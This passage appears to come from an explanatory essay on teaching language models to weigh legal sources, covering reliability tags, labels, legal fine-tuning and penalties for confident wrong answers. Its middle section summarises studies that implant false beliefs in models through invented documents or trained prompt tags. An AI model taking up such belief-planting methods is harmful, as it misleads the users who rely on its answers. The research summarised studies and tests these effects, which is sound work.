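People often ask legal questions in a sentence or two. Suppose a developer labels training documents by state, and someone later asks, "I was slightly at fault in a bike crash in Baltimore. Can I claim?" The model might know Maryland's rule well but fail to connect Baltimore with Maryland, because it never had to infer the state during training. The assistant could reduce this risk by identifying the state first and adding its label to the prompt. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiment, models trained with labels predicted text much better when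 the labels were present.

### Learning which labels to trust

A model might also learn from experience that documents with one label tend to be right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, with many of the names replaced by random aliases.

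In the first stage, the model trained on statements that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. The training data also included separate questions and answers about the aliases. The answers agreed with statements that had the reliable tag and contradicted those that had the unreliable tag. For example, if the statement about xyz had the reliable tag, the answers were consistent with xyz having been a queen.

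In the second stage, the model was trained on statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when they had been introduced with the reliable tag. Its earlier training had changed how readily it learned new information, an effect called "implicit meta-learning".

The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It also appeared in models from other families with up to 7 billion parameters. Among the Pythia models, it grew with size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can only partly explain the difference, and they stress that they used toy data.

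Part of the effect may have come from the model learning to discount the unreliable tag. In one test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages.

Models can also learn errors from a source that is usually right. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model learned false statements with that tag more readily than true statements with the unreliable tag, even though answers in the training text contradicted the false ones. A model could likewise accept the claim that reoffending rates are "frightening and high" because it appears in Supreme Court opinions, which are usually reliable about the law.

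The biggest obstacle for disputed claims is that "reliable" in this experiment meant consistent with the rest of the training text. A model could therefore treat a popular error as true, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, and implicit meta-learning could then strengthen that error.

### Evidence from larger models

The closest tests on larger models used different designs, so they neither confirm nor refute the result. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. It made no difference to the false belief whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous and credible, fictional or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it mattered more whether the documents were consistent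 with each other and stated the claim directly.

This result suggests that a model may not discount a legal myth just because bloggers wrote most of the documents repeating it. However, Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another, and the model had no training in which some sources proved wrong. A fairer test would first give a large model that kind of training.

Two other experiments show that parts of the process can work in newer models. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. The model could then name one of them from examples of that chatbot's answers. It had connected the examples with a description from its training, much as Pythia had to connect questions with statements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to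 treat any text inside a special tag in its prompt as true. After training, it treated new false facts inside the tag as true 86% of the time, up from 9%.

Ordinary training does not appear to teach models to trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, although neither had much effect.

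Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth, but no better at judging sources. Some simple instructions helped, including asking the model to rate the source before answering. The experiment used news sites and isolated figures, so it provides little direct evidence about statutes and judgments, but it gives no reason to expect larger models to learn to rank sources without help.

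### Fine-tuning on legal questions

Developers can also fine-tune a model on correct legal answers. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, did this for Chinese law. They collected about 16,000 questions and had GPT-4-turbo write answers using the text of real statutes. For the questions from an existing dataset, they had GPT-4-turbo draft an answer, looked up the real statute closest to each one the draft cited, and had the model revise the draft to match.

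The researchers first trained the model to imitate these answers. They then trained it on pairs, each containing a good answer and one the model had written, to make the good answer more probable relative to its own. After each round, they removed the questions the model now answered well, so that training concentrated on the hard ones.

The test used 1,988 questions, some from a law firm's clients and some from criminal judgments. A cited statute counted as correct only if its name, number and content were all accurate. By that standard, 38.4% of the statutes the trained model cited were correct, a higher share than for GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, both of which newer models have since replaced. The trained model's legal claims were also more truthful than the original model's, but only by 6.6%.

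After fine-tuning, more than six in ten citations from Hu and colleagues' model still contained an error. Searching the database they used to correct their training answers would be a safer way to recite statutes. Fine-tuning could be more useful for deciding which statute is relevant, where their model improved by 37%. The study doesn't show whether fine-tuning can teach a model to separate holdings from dicta, because the authorities checked were statutes.

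*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained on accurate reference answers were less factual than models trained on text they had generated themselves. One possible reason is that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned also teaches it to sound confident about things it doesn't know.

The study got better results by using a model's internal numbers to remove claims it appeared to represent as false than by checking claims against outside documents. This method is risky for popular legal errors because the model may have learned the error, in which case the filter would keep it and remove the correction.

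Another option is to train models to weigh sources. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li and Chu, 2026) found that most models could not tell helpful outside information from harmful information, and that fine-tuning on varied examples of both significantly improved their ability to do so. Training data for legal questions should include official-looking documents that models should not follow, such as a judgment that a higher court has reversed.

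### Rewards that penalise confident errors

Models often guess because many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. The usual remedy is to score a correct answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

if it answers. This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so below that level it pays to abstain.

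Suppose a model is asked how many days a tenant has to appeal against an eviction. The table shows its expected score for answering when it is 60% or 90% likely to be right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 | 0.5 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 4, it should abstain when it is only 60% confident, which is sensible because a tenant who trusts a wrong deadline could lose their home. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to score retrieval systems, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests penalties of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Test designers should check the arithmetic, because *Why Language Models Hallucinate* pairs a 75% confidence target with a penalty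 of 2, but the formula gives 3.

How a reward scores abstaining can change how often a model abstains. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model soon almost stopped abstaining when its reward treated "I don't know" like a wrong answer. It continued to abstain on some questions when correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions were scored separately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar reward to medical questions and mathematics, but lets the developer vary the score for abstaining.

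Training can also fail in the opposite direction, with the model abstaining every time. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that treating abstention as one more possible answer can make training collapse. Many of these methods have a model answer the same question several times and then reinforce the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. An alternative is to reward correct answers and also score the model's stated confidence, so that it loses more for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence than for one given with 60%.

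A single penalty for wrong answers doesn't suit every legal question, since a wrong appeal deadline usually does more harm than a wrong date for an old case. *Honesty over Accuracy* trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead describes a method that lets users set the required confidence for one model. An assistant could then require more confidence for deadlines than for legal history.

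For open legal questions, scoring also needs to give full credit for correctly saying "the law is unsettled", which is a different answer from "I don't know". Without that credit, the model would learn to abstain or pick a side. With it, and a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the assistant that was 95% sure no binding ruling on scooters existed would have an expected score of 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 for calling the law unsettled. Saying that the statute definitely covers scooters would have an expected score of at best 0.05 − 4 × 0.95 = −3.75.

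The answer key also has to be right. If its writers took the 80% reoffending figure from a court opinion, training would reward the model for repeating the figure and penalise corrections. The model would then become more careful about disagreeing with the key, even where the key is wrong.

### Applying these methods to legal authority

| Method | What the experiments used | What is missing for legal authority |
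|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | General benchmarks | Labels for the parts of a judgment |
| Reliability tags | Aliases for famous people | A measure of reliability other than agreement with the rest of the text |
| Legal fine-tuning | Chinese statutes | Holdings, dicta and overruled cases |
| Penalties for errors | Factual questions, medicine and mathematics | Credit for recognising unsettled law |

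Developers would have to label the passages of a court decision separately as holding, dicta, dissent or a party's argument, rather than give the whole document one label. In *Trump v. Barbara*, for example, the majority opinion and Thomas's much longer dissent are in the same decision and would share a web address. A model that learned to treat that address as reliable would treat both opinions as reliable.

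Court opinions usually put dissents under a heading but often don't mark their holdings. Scholars dispute whether the famous passage in *Dodge v. Ford* is binding, so labeling it as binding would mean taking a side. Labeling such passages as disputed would be safer, but it requires paying more than one lawyer to read them.

Labeling a source as governmental causes a different problem, because governments are often parties to the dispute. The Department of Justice's brief in *Barbara* is an official document, but it argued for the losing side. A useful label would therefore record a document's role in the dispute as well as its publisher.

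Labels also go out of date. Decades of later cases confirmed the 1984 Supreme Court ruling on deference to US agencies, so a model could have learned to rely heavily on it. The Court has since overruled it. The label "Supreme Court holding" would still be accurate, but relying on the ruling would be a mistake. Adding the ruling's date would not solve this, since many older rulings are still in force. The label must show whether the ruling is still good law, so developers must update it and retrain the model after a reversal.

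Training order might help a little. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned in six stages retained a trace of when it had learned each piece of information. A developer could present rulings in chronological order, but the model would still have to learn that the newest ruling does not always prevail.

Researchers could test several of these problems by adapting Krasheninnikov and colleagues' design to an invented state with its own courts. In the first stage, later cases would follow passages tagged as holdings but not those tagged as dicta or dissents. The second stage would introduce new judgments, including some in which a higher court overruled an earlier holding. The model would then answer questions about the state's current law. To test whether the model distinguishes authority from popularity, researchers could repeat some dissents and overruled holdings far more often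 than the rulings in force and check whether it still followed the law.
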